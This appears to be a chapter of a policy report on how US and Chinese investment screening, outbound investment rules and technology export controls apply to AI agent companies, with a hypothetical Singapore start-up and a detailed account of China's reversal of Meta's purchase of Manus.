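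### Visibility and deterrence

Defenders of screening can accept most of these gaps and still think it worthwhile, because officials learn from filings and the prospect of a review deters some buyers.

Screening gives the government a fairly good view of investments when investors file, because officials learn who is behind a fund and what rights they want. If the same Chinese investor asked for observer seats at five agent companies, officials would learn what that investor thinks Chinese developers lack. CFIUS also searches for unreported deals, using tips, press reports, commercial databases and intelligence. In 2025 it found thousands of possible cases, looked closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. That year the Treasury set up an office of scientists and engineers to help assess deals, which should help it judge software that is not on any list. But a small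 stake in a private start-up may leave almost no public trace, and CFIUS has the least power over such deals.

Deterrence is harder to prove because nobody counts the offers that investors decide not to make. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, while CFIUS was becoming stricter. Beijing was also restricting investment abroad, so screening can explain only part of the fall. The British figures are also ambiguous. Goodwin suggests that ministers may be intervening less because companies no longer attempt risky deals, or because the law catches too many harmless ones.

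Screening is probably best at deterring purchases of whole companies. A company that wants to buy Pellworth faces months of delay, lawyers' fees and the chance of a forced sale years later, and its lenders will ask about all three. If it gives up and hires two of the engineers instead, it gets their judgement and their memory of what failed, but it would need time and money to replace the other 38 people, the repository and the 5,000 broken programs.

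## Limits on investment in foreign AI companies

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies. Since January 2025, the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. Chinese AI developers can raise money elsewhere, so the case for these limits depends largely on what American investors provide besides money.

### What investors bring besides money

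President Biden's August 2023 executive order, which led to the programme, named several such benefits, including a better reputation, help with management, access to markets, and introductions to skilled people and other investors. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, often provide them. A partner may join a start-up's board, help it find a head of engineering and persuade a first large customer to try the product. A partner with seats on several boards also learns what each company tried and abandoned, the kind of experience that Pellworth's engineers carry in their heads.

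Research on American start-ups supports part of this theory. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied start-ups whose investors could reach them more quickly after an airline opened a new route. The investors had already put in their money, so any change probably came from their involvement. The start-ups then produced about 3% more patents, and later patents cited theirs about 6% more often. Attentive investors seem to help, but the gain is modest and may come more from closer supervision than from technical advice.

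The evidence on Chinese AI companies is mostly about money. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University counted 2,299 investments in such companies between 2015 and 2021. US investors took part in 401 (17%) of them. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the total, including money from non-US co-investors. In February 2024 a House committee reported that five American venture firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, and argued that the firms' expertise had also helped those companies. American investors were therefore well placed to pass on know-how, but that doesn't show that any Chinese AI product depended on it. Craig Singleton, quoted by Wiseman and Tang, claims that capital speeds up military-relevant abilities "just as surely as technology transfer can", which goes well beyond this evidence.

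Chinese companies also had many other backers. More than four-fifths of the deals that Weinstein and Luong counted had no American investor. DeepSeek built R1 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. Alibaba led an investment of about $1 billion in Moonshot in 2024, and a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Z.ai the same year. By then, some of the American expertise also belonged to a Chinese firm. Sequoia Capital, a leading Californian venture firm, announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HongShan. HongShan's partners kept their experience and contacts and have invested in Moonshot.

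An investor who explains how to build a good harness is usually passing on EAR99 technology and needs no licence. For agents, this weakens the argument by opponents of outbound limits that sanctions and export controls can deal with the risk (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But a Chinese founder can learn much of what an investor would explain from public code and essays like Ji's. American investors probably make the most difference to an unknown start-up, because a famous backer makes it easier to recruit good engineers.

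### The rule in force since January 2025

CFIUS officials examine each deal that comes before them and can negotiate conditions. Under the outbound programme, officials do neither, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm. Investors work out for themselves whether the rule, Part 850, bans a deal, requires a report or does not apply. They can file the report up to 30 days after a reportable deal closes, so the company may already have the money and some of the advice by then.

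The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent banned deals by foreign companies they control. The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that come with a board seat or a share of profits, joint ventures, new operations in China, and some stakes in foreign funds.

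The rule applies only if the other party is Chinese, as the rule defines it, and works on a listed technology. A company counts as Chinese if it is registered or headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or has its principal place of business there. It also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board. A parent company elsewhere can be covered if more than half of its revenue, profit, investment spending or running costs comes through Chinese companies doing listed work. Investors must make a reasonable effort to check these facts, and deliberately avoiding them is no protection.

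For AI, the rule looks at how much computing a system's training took and what the system is for.

| Test for the Chinese company's AI system | Investor must report the deal | Deal is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10^23 | More than 10^25, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological |
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Designed for such use, among others | Designed only for such use, or the company intends such use |
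| Cyber security, digital forensics, testing of computer defences, or control of robots | The company intends such use | No separate ban |

A reportable deal is also illegal if the company is on certain US blacklists, such as the Entity List. BIS added Z.ai to that list in January 2025, so Americans cannot buy a private stake in it, regardless of the size of its models.

The computing thresholds aged badly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, so almost any serious language model now passes the lower threshold. The upper one was too high to cover DeepSeek at the moment when it alarmed Washington. R1 was built on V3, a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers in its weights) for each token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

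6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek used a third of the training compute at which the ban begins. An American fund could therefore have bought a stake in the company in January 2025 and would only have had to notify the Treasury afterwards, unless DeepSeek intended a military or surveillance use.

Agent companies pose a different problem because many of them don't train models. The rule's definition of an AI system includes any software that "operates in whole or in part using" a model, which plainly covers a harness. The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that trade with China, asked the Treasury to delete that part of the definition. The Treasury kept it, but under notes in the final rule, a company that builds software on somebody else's model counts as developing an AI system only if it does design work on the model or substantially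 modifies it.

The investment rules would therefore probably not cover a Shenzhen company just like Pellworth. It would sell a security agent, which is a listed use, but rent its model from someone else. An American fund could buy 30% of the company, take a board seat and send a retired head of engineering to advise it, all without telling the Treasury. If the company retrained an open model for its customers, the fund would have to report the deal.

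### The proposal of October 2026

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Under the text, United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury must require reports of some deals and may ban others. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act has no effect until the Treasury issues new regulations.

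The Treasury proposed new limits on investment in foreign AI companies on 22 October 2026, as Part 851. The public has until 7 December to comment, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027, which is 450 days after the act became law. Part 850 stays in force until then, and the new rule would not apply to earlier deals, as *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) explains.

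Under the proposal, Americans could not make a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", a term that includes ordinary AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order three weeks before the proposal, and that the Treasury adopted the new term. The proposal would also remove the computing thresholds, and investors could no longer go ahead with an AI deal by reporting it.

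According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the definition of an SI system covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and drones. On that reading, the ban would apply to both Pellworth's Shenzhen twin and a Shanghai company whose agent books restaurant tables.

The US Treasury explains that Part 851 adopts some definitions and concepts from Part 850 where the act allows it. If the final rule keeps the notes about other companies' models in full, a Chinese company that only builds a harness around a rented model could still accept American investment. Without those notes, the ban would cover most of China's agent industry.

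Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single measure to pick out the advanced models. The DeepSeek figures support that view. A flat ban is also easier to follow, since investors no longer have to find out how much computing went into a model, which many companies keep secret. But it also stops many harmless investments. Under the act, the Treasury should choose "the least burdensome alternative" that achieves its aims, and investors could reasonably object that a ban on backing a restaurant-booking agent is more burdensome than necessary.

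Investment limits would also reduce what American investors learn about Chinese AI. A director of a Chinese company sees its products, budgets and failures, and Chinese developers are close enough behind the leaders to have methods worth knowing. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury has a similar worry that American drug companies could lose access to Chinese biotechnology discoveries while European companies keep it.

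The proposal adds biotechnology to the listed technologies, along with supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which the act required. It also adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the list of countries.

### Who would count as Chinese

The Treasury also wants to cover companies that have moved their headquarters out of China. Part 851 would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities are in China, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group links this change to the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, which the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing after Manus moved to Singapore.

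Part 851 would also cover a company if a Chinese citizen, company or government body had the power to direct its managers through votes, a contract "or otherwise", according to Rhodium Group. The current rule applies a similar test only to the Chinese government. For Chinese citizens and companies, coverage depends on shares and votes.

This part of the proposal could face a legal challenge. According to Sidley (2026), the act covers companies under the "direction or control" of a listed country, its political leaders or its companies, and lets the Treasury define that phrase. The act's wording does not include control by ordinary citizens, so an investor could argue that the Treasury has gone further than Congress did.

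Americans who work for foreign investors would have new duties as well. Currently, an American partner in a Singapore fund may not direct a deal that would be illegal for an American fund. She can comply by taking no part in the decision, documents or negotiations. Part 851 would also require her to report any notifiable deal she directs. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* traces this change to the act itself. The wider ban matters more for AI, because she would have to stay out of every covered investment in a Chinese agent company. Foreign funds may therefore decide against having American partners.

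### A stake in a Singapore start-up

Merbok is a hypothetical company in Singapore that sells an AI agent for office work. Its two founders, both Chinese citizens, together own 45% of the shares and hold two of the five board seats. None of the other owners is Chinese. A shareholder agreement lets the founders choose the chief executive and approve the company's plans. Merbok trained its own model using 10^24 operations. A Californian fund offers $20 million for a tenth of the company and one of the other board seats.

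The fund has nothing to report under Part 850. Merbok is registered, headquartered and managed in Singapore, and Chinese owners hold less than half of it. The founders' agreement does not change this, because the founders are not the Chinese government. Training the model used ten times the reporting threshold for computing, but that threshold applies only to companies that count as Chinese.

The deal would probably be illegal under Part 851, because the agreement gives two Chinese citizens the power to direct the company's management and Merbok develops an AI system. The fund could ask the Treasury for an exemption in the national interest, but the prospect of a good return would not be enough to justify one.

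Small changes to Merbok would produce different results.

| If instead... | Part 850 | Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The founders own 60% | Report the deal | Banned |
| The founders own 60% and Merbok only builds a harness around a rented model | Usually nothing to report | Depends on whether the final rule counts this as developing an AI system |
| Both founders become Singapore citizens | Nothing to report | Allowed, unless Merbok's main business is in China or someone else Chinese controls it |
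| Most of Merbok's engineers work for its subsidiary in Shenzhen | Report the deal if more than half of Merbok's costs or income comes through the subsidiary | Banned |

The founders' citizenship is a poor guide to risk here, as it is in the deemed export rules. Founders who became Singaporeans would lose their Chinese citizenship, because China does not recognise dual nationality, but they would keep their friends in Beijing and whatever they had learned from the fund.

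Merbok might also try to save the deal by cancelling the shareholders' agreement. That may not be enough, because the words "or otherwise" could cover a Chinese citizen who directs a company as its chief executive. If the Treasury reads them that way, the ban would apply to start-ups in London or Toronto whose only connection with China is their chief executive's citizenship.

### What investors and engineers could still do

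Most of the exceptions concern passive investments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Treasury designed Part 850 for investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". Americans may therefore buy publicly traded shares if they get only the usual rights of a small shareholder. They may also put up to $2 million into a fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their money for covered deals.

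The proposal would keep the exception for listed shares and apply only to investments of more than $50,000. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the act also exempts routine work by banks, such as underwriting and processing payments.

The exception for publicly traded shares makes sense if the main danger is that American investors give advice, since someone who buys a few shares of MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange has no say in how it trains its models. It makes much less sense if the danger is that they provide money. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and a company with a high share price can raise money by selling new shares or use them to pay its staff.

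An American company can also buy out all the Chinese owners of a business, provided the business no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. This exception helps the United States acquire know-how, because the buyer gets the code and often the engineers, though China may refuse to let them go.

The rule does not cover advice given without investment. An experienced American could coach the founders of a Shenzhen start-up, paid or unpaid, and need permission only if she passed on technology that export law controls. The rules on staying out of a deal also leave room for advice. They bar the American partner in the Singapore fund from helping to negotiate the deal, but they do not prevent her from advising the start-up once her colleagues have invested.

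Part 850 also doesn't cover taking a job at a Chinese company, and it expressly lets Americans accept shares in one as pay. A partner in a Californian fund might be barred from investing in Moonshot, while an engineer at one of the fund's American companies could join Moonshot and receive shares. The engineer would almost certainly bring more useful knowledge about agents than the investor would.

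The rule also doesn't cover open-source work or most trade. An American can improve a Chinese company's public harness, sell it ordinary software or buy its agent, because none of these is an investment. The rule can cover a joint venture, but not a simple contract to license code. It therefore limits only one way of passing on most of the know-how in an agent, and easier ways remain open.

Under Part 850, the Treasury can fine an investor who makes a banned investment up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Someone who breaks the rule deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell the stake, but a sale can't take back advice the investor has already given the company.

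### Europe's review and the need for allies

The European Commission chose to gather evidence first. In January 2025 it recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology since the start of 2021, and report their findings by the end of June 2026. The recommendation was not binding and gave governments no new power to block deals.

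The European review is broader than the American programme. It covers investments in all countries outside the EU, and it includes transfers of assets such as intellectual property as well as purchases of companies. It could therefore cover a European agent company that licensed its code to a partner in Shenzhen, whereas Part 850 would not cover a similar licence from Pellworth. But the recommendation did not create a reporting duty like the one in Part 850, so a government can learn about such deals only if companies answer its questions.

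The Treasury had also collected roughly 100 reports from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors before it proposed its ban. The reports covered chips as well as AI, so officials had a fairly small sample of AI deals on which to base a flat prohibition.

Investors from other countries could undo much of the ban's effect. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to encourage allies to adopt similar controls, and Part 850 already lets it exempt certain deals in countries that address the risk themselves. Rhodium Group expects Washington to pressure its trading partners using the economic security clauses in recent trade deals. Until those partners adopt similar controls, a fund in Paris could buy the 10% stake in Merbok that the Californian fund had to give up. Merbok would still get its $20 million and an experienced director, and the French fund could also introduce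 it to good engineers.

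## China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Merbok's situation resembles that of Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders moved it from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal, although Meta had already paid and Manus's staff had started working at Meta.

### What Manus had to sell

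Manus had no leading model of its own. Its agent ran on models from other companies, such as Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus*, 2026). *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which the agent opened a ZIP file of job applications, scored them against the user's criteria and wrote a document ranking the best candidates. The agent did this in a virtual computer without a person operating it.

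Meta was therefore buying a harness, the people who built it, a paying business and a large number of records of agents at work. Meta said in its announcement, reproduced by Fierce Network, that Manus had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created over 80 million virtual computers. A competitor could not get records on that scale by copying the harness's design.

Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, according to the investment research firm Sacra, so Meta paid about $19 million per employee. The price was about 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue of $100 million. The Decoder described the purchase as a way to get a working system and an experienced team without starting from scratch.

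### From Beijing to Singapore

*腾讯洽购Manus* (林, 2026) reports that Xiao Hong, a serial entrepreneur, registered the company behind Manus in Beijing on 20 April 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several AI models in one place. The company's early funding came from Chinese investors, including the venture firm ZhenFund and later Tencent and HongShan. The Manus agent launched in March 2025 by invitation only, and resellers asked as much as 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an invitation.

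The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment the next month that valued the company at nearly $500 million, almost six times its value in December 2024. In May the US Treasury began looking into whether the deal broke its new limits on investment in Chinese technology. Benchmark had a good argument that the deal did not, because Manus built its agent around other companies' models.

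Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China in July. The move was useful because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China and foreign investors are more comfortable with a Singapore company. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) adds that Manus may have wanted to avoid American scrutiny and gain access to advanced Nvidia chips.

Critics call this strategy "Singapore-washing", meaning a company changes its address but keeps its Chinese technology and people. Other companies had tried similar moves with little success. TikTok set up an international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States. The fashion retailer Shein became a Singaporean company as it prepared to list its shares in New York, but had not listed anywhere by April 2026.

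Meta completed its purchase on 29 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and would end its services and operations in China. Manus also dismissed its remaining staff there, according to Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent*. These steps addressed American worries about Chinese influence but made matters worse for Beijing, because they cut the last formal ties between China and a product that Chinese engineers had developed there.

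### The order of 27 April

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced on 8 January 2026 that it and other agencies would examine the deal. It named the laws on export control, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). During the inquiry, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely does this to people who may face investigation.

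On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, published a one-line decision that prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The statement gave no reasons and did not mention Meta by name (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). The decision came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

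The NDRC used China's rules on security review of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021, rather than any of the laws that MOFCOM had named in January. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this is probably the first publicly reported use of the security review rules to prohibit a foreign purchase in AI.

The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the reviews, and an office at the NDRC runs them. Foreign investors must file before they invest in military sectors, or before they take control of a Chinese business in another important field, such as key technologies or internet services. Control includes owning more than half of the company or being able to materially influence its business decisions, staff, finances or technology. The office has 15 working days for an initial review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, and it can extend the special review. It can approve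 a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

The rules also cover completed deals. Officials can make an investor sell its shares or assets and restore the situation before the investment. This may explain why the NDRC chose the security review. An export control case would probably have depended on whether Manus's code matched a listed technology, whereas the review let officials reject the whole purchase.

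China's investment review rules cover indirect investment, and Manus had grown out of companies registered in Beijing. This may explain how a Chinese review could reach the sale of a Singapore company to an American one. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, argues that officials look at the substance of a business rather than the location of its holding company. In his view, Manus was still Chinese because its founders came from China and its engineers had developed most of the technology there. He thinks officials probably also worried about data connected to China and about helping a large American competitor.

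These are Zhou's inferences, because the NDRC gave no explanation. His approach also has no obvious limit. If technology stays Chinese because engineers first wrote it in Beijing, a company could spend ten years in Singapore, rewrite all its code and still need China's permission to sell itself. American screening depends more on where a business operates. If Pellworth closed its San Francisco office, moved everyone to Toronto and then sold itself to a Chinese buyer, CFIUS would probably have no US business to review, unless it could show that the move was part of a plan to evade the law.

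The published order did not specify what Meta had to return. Shares are easy to identify, but the order did not mention source code, records of agent runs or what Meta's engineers had learned. It also gave no deadline. Meta may have received fuller instructions in private, but other companies had only the one-line statement for guidance.

### How Meta and Manus separated

By April, Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, and Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan had received their money from the sale, according to Bloomberg (2026). Meta had also built Manus into its advertising system.

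Meta nevertheless did not contest the order. It had good reasons to cooperate, since the founders could not leave China and Chinese companies buy billions of dollars of advertising on Facebook and Instagram each year. From the start of June, Manus employees could no longer use Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's staff could not use Manus for internal work. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* reports that a memo told Meta's staff to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems. Manus's customers could still connect the agent to Meta's advertising tools that month, much as they could to Gmail.

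The Next Web (2026) reported that the founders had tried to raise $1 billion for a buyback. A group of investors that included Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan eventually bought the company from Meta for $2 billion. Manus announced on 11 August that it would leave Meta and formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders still in charge.

The reversal disrupted some users' work. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) gave certain customers 12 days to save any work they had created since 29 December, the day of Meta's purchase. Manus then deleted that work on 23 and 24 August. According to Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), people who had opened accounts after the purchase lost the whole account, including the websites and slide presentations the agent had made for them. From 25 August they could upload their saved copies and carry on.

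The deletion may have had little to do with Beijing, although it looks like a way of returning Manus to its position before the sale. Manus attributed it to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" without naming the jurisdictions. It gave the deadlines in American and central European time as well as Singapore time, and each customer had to choose to hand the data back. Those details would fit privacy rules, or American concern about data passing from Meta to a company with Chinese owners. Deleting Manus's records does not remove copies that Meta may have made, and neither company has said publicly whether Meta had any.

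### What Meta may have kept

Meta and Manus worked together for about five months, from the end of December to the start of June. During that time, Meta's engineers could have asked why Manus's agent handled a task in a particular way, which designs had failed and which of its many tests were worth running. Collins found that physicists learned to build lasers through conversations and visits of this kind. An order to reverse the purchase cannot take back anything the engineers learned this way.

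On 8 September, a week after Manus became independent, Meta launched its own agent, Muse. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and work towards long-term goals. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, and Manus's agent also worked in a virtual computer. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta offered nothing of its own in April that could do the multistep work Manus was designed for.

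There is no public evidence that Muse contains Manus's code or that former Manus engineers helped build it, though the timing suggests there may be a connection. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the company built the agent "from the ground up". If that is accurate, it rules out copied code but not lessons learned from colleagues. Running an agent in a virtual computer is a common design, so that similarity proves little.

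Meta had other sources of know-how. In March it bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and hired the employees of Dreamer, a start-up whose customers could create agents without writing code. Meta's Muse Spark model already had a mode in which several research agents worked on one question. According to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), Meta increased its own work on agents after the deal collapsed. If most of the work on Muse began then, Meta took a little over four months to release it, about as long as Google took to release Antigravity after hiring the Windsurf team. A company with Meta's money and engineers might have done that without any contact with Manus.

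The June memo is also weak evidence. Moving Manus projects onto Meta's systems could mean only saving reports and small programs that Meta's staff had made with the agent, so it doesn't show that Meta kept the harness. A list of Manus employees who stayed at Meta, or a comparison of the two programs by someone with access to both, would be better evidence, but neither is public.

Knowledge may also have moved from Meta to Manus. While Meta owned it, Manus could learn how to sell an agent to advertisers and reach far more customers. Its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. It was uncertain whether Manus could keep growing so quickly outside Meta, according to 金融界's *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026), a summary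 of Financial Times reporting.

### Who owns Manus now

The order did not restore Manus's previous ownership. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that Benchmark, an American firm and the largest shareholder before the sale, took no part in the buyback, and that Tencent, a Chinese company, acquired Benchmark's former stake. Tencent is now the largest shareholder, although people familiar with the talks said in July that it would not have control.

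| Date | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ZhenFund invests | $14 million |
| August 2023 | ZhenFund invests again | $50 million |
| December 2024 | HongShan and Tencent join | $85 million |
| April 2025 | Benchmark leads a $75 million round | Nearly $500 million |
| December 2025 | Meta buys the company | About $2 billion |
| August 2026 | Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and others buy it back | $2 billion |
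| October 2026 | Boyu Capital and IDG Capital lead a round of over $500 million | Reportedly $4 billion |

Meta got its money back but did not profit from Manus's growth. The buyers paid the December price, although Manus's revenue was by then roughly five times as high. Two months later, new investors reportedly valued the company at twice that price. Benchmark seems to have done well, since Manus's value had quadrupled between Benchmark's investment and the sale to Meta.

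Manus is also moving closer to China again. It plans to hire in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). In June it was considering a joint venture registered in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong. Manus would not start the listing process before 2027, according to a source cited by AsiaOne.

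### A choice for other founders

Chinese founders who want American money or customers now have a harder decision. If they stay in China, they have trouble getting American investment and advanced chips. If they build a company in China and then move it, Beijing may stop them from selling it. Gordon suggests that some will found their companies abroad instead. China would then lose the engineers' work years earlier than it would have lost Manus, and its officials would have less chance to review these companies.

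Beijing also put pressure on companies that had stayed in China. Moonshot and ByteDance received warnings, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites, and officials were considering whether AI companies should need approval before taking American investment. New Chinese rules on outbound investment followed in July.

Nobody has published figures on how many founders have changed their plans, but the effect on buyers is easier to predict. An American company that wants to buy a Chinese-founded agent start-up must now consider that it could pay the full price, spend months combining the two businesses and then have to separate them. Zhou advises buyers to assess the risk of a Chinese review before they sign, even if the start-up has moved its headquarters and cut its staff in China.

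### Effective control or costly signal

Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan and colleagues that China was showing it would "play hardball" over AI talent and capabilities, and that the ban could deter similar purchases. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, takes the case as a sign that Beijing will not let companies get around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). The result supports both views, since Meta, one of the world's richest companies, gave up a business it had already paid for, and Manus's founders kept running it.

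The order also denied Meta the team's later work, including a new harness that Manus released in October with a new version of its agent. Manus says the harness uses 23.2% fewer tokens on some tasks and runs over 28% faster.

Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic, and thinks Beijing may have acted mainly because the company had so openly tried to escape its authority. Manus depended on American models, had published many of its design rules and competed with free copies. While officials were reviewing the sale, much of the attention in the field moved to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and OpenAI hired its creator. Denying Meta one harness could not stop it from building agents. Meta went only about three months without a general-purpose agent for consumers, between the June separation and the launch of Muse.

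The case shows more clearly that China can control a company than that it can control know-how. Investment screening was effective for the shares, the brand and the team's future work, but it came too late to prevent five months of conversations in Singapore. A review before the sale closed would have been more effective, if the founders had filed or officials had known about the talks.

The exit ban was probably as important as the review. Meta had bought a team whose leaders could no longer travel to work with it, and the NDRC could not have achieved that by cancelling the share sale. If a founder registers her company in Singapore from the start and hires all her engineers there, Chinese officials have much weaker grounds for a security review. But if she is a Chinese citizen, they could still stop her from leaving the next time she visits China.

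## China's rules on AI technology leaving the country

The NDRC reversed Meta's purchase of Manus through a foreign investment review, so it never had to decide whether Manus's code was a controlled technology. China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In October 2026 the government proposed adding AI agents to the catalogue, with limits such as the number of steps an agent can plan. The American control list has no comparable entry.

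### How the catalogue works

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology have managed the country's technology export catalogue since 2001. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a Japanese trade agency's guide to the rules, reports four revisions up to July 2025. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. They can export any other technology without a licence once they have registered the contract.

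Under China's rules, exporting technology means moving it out of the country through trade, investment or technical cooperation. This includes selling a patent, licensing code, handing over a trade secret and providing technical services, so an engineer's explanation can count as an export, just as a file can.

The catalogue has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. An American engineer employed in Beijing can normally read restricted code there because the code has not left the country. According to 商务部、科技部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the notice of the last adopted revision, technologies with both civilian and military uses belong under a separate export control system. The law behind that system also covers supplying a controlled item to a foreigner, and its wording does not require the item to cross a border.

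A company that wants to export a restricted technology must first apply to officials, who have 30 working days to review the application. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent, which allows the company to begin substantive talks with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the company applies for the export licence, which can take another 15 working days. Together the two stages can take nine weeks, close to the 62 days that BIS took on average in 2025. But Chinese officials get involved much earlier in a deal, and can stop it before the two sides have agreed a price.

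### The TikTok entry

The catalogue became important for AI software on 28 August 2020, when the ministries added "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to the restricted list. This describes a recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses the next video for each TikTok user. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

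The next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending its sale talks. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules. The sale then stalled, though American court rulings and Trump's election defeat also contributed.

When Congress passed a new law in 2024 to force a sale, ByteDance still needed a Chinese licence to transfer the algorithm. In September 2025 a Chinese official said the two governments had agreed on a solution that included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of a new American company and licensed the algorithm to it. The company was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

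The entry gave China a veto over the terms of the sale, and ByteDance still owns the algorithm. But the entry did little to keep know-how about recommendation systems in China. Instagram had launched its own short-video feed before the ministries revised the catalogue, and ByteDance engineers published a paper on one of the company's recommendation systems in 2022.

### The entries on agents

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the official text in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

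*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, lists the limits in the restricted entry on agents (266505X). A technology is restricted if it meets all the limits in any one row below.

| Type of agent technology | Limits |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
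| Cooperation between agents | At least 60 agents working at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool and 90% success in combining three or more |
| Fast decisions in changing conditions | Plans at least 20 steps deep or runs at least 10 agents at once; decides within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; beats 90% of people on a standard test of strategic play |

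The first three rows describe what a good harness does for office work or programming. South Reviews expects them to affect agent frameworks from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It links the fourth row to military technology, but notes that the row could also cover the software behind computer players in strategy games. Companies could still sell the games abroad, but they would need a licence to export the decision software on its own.

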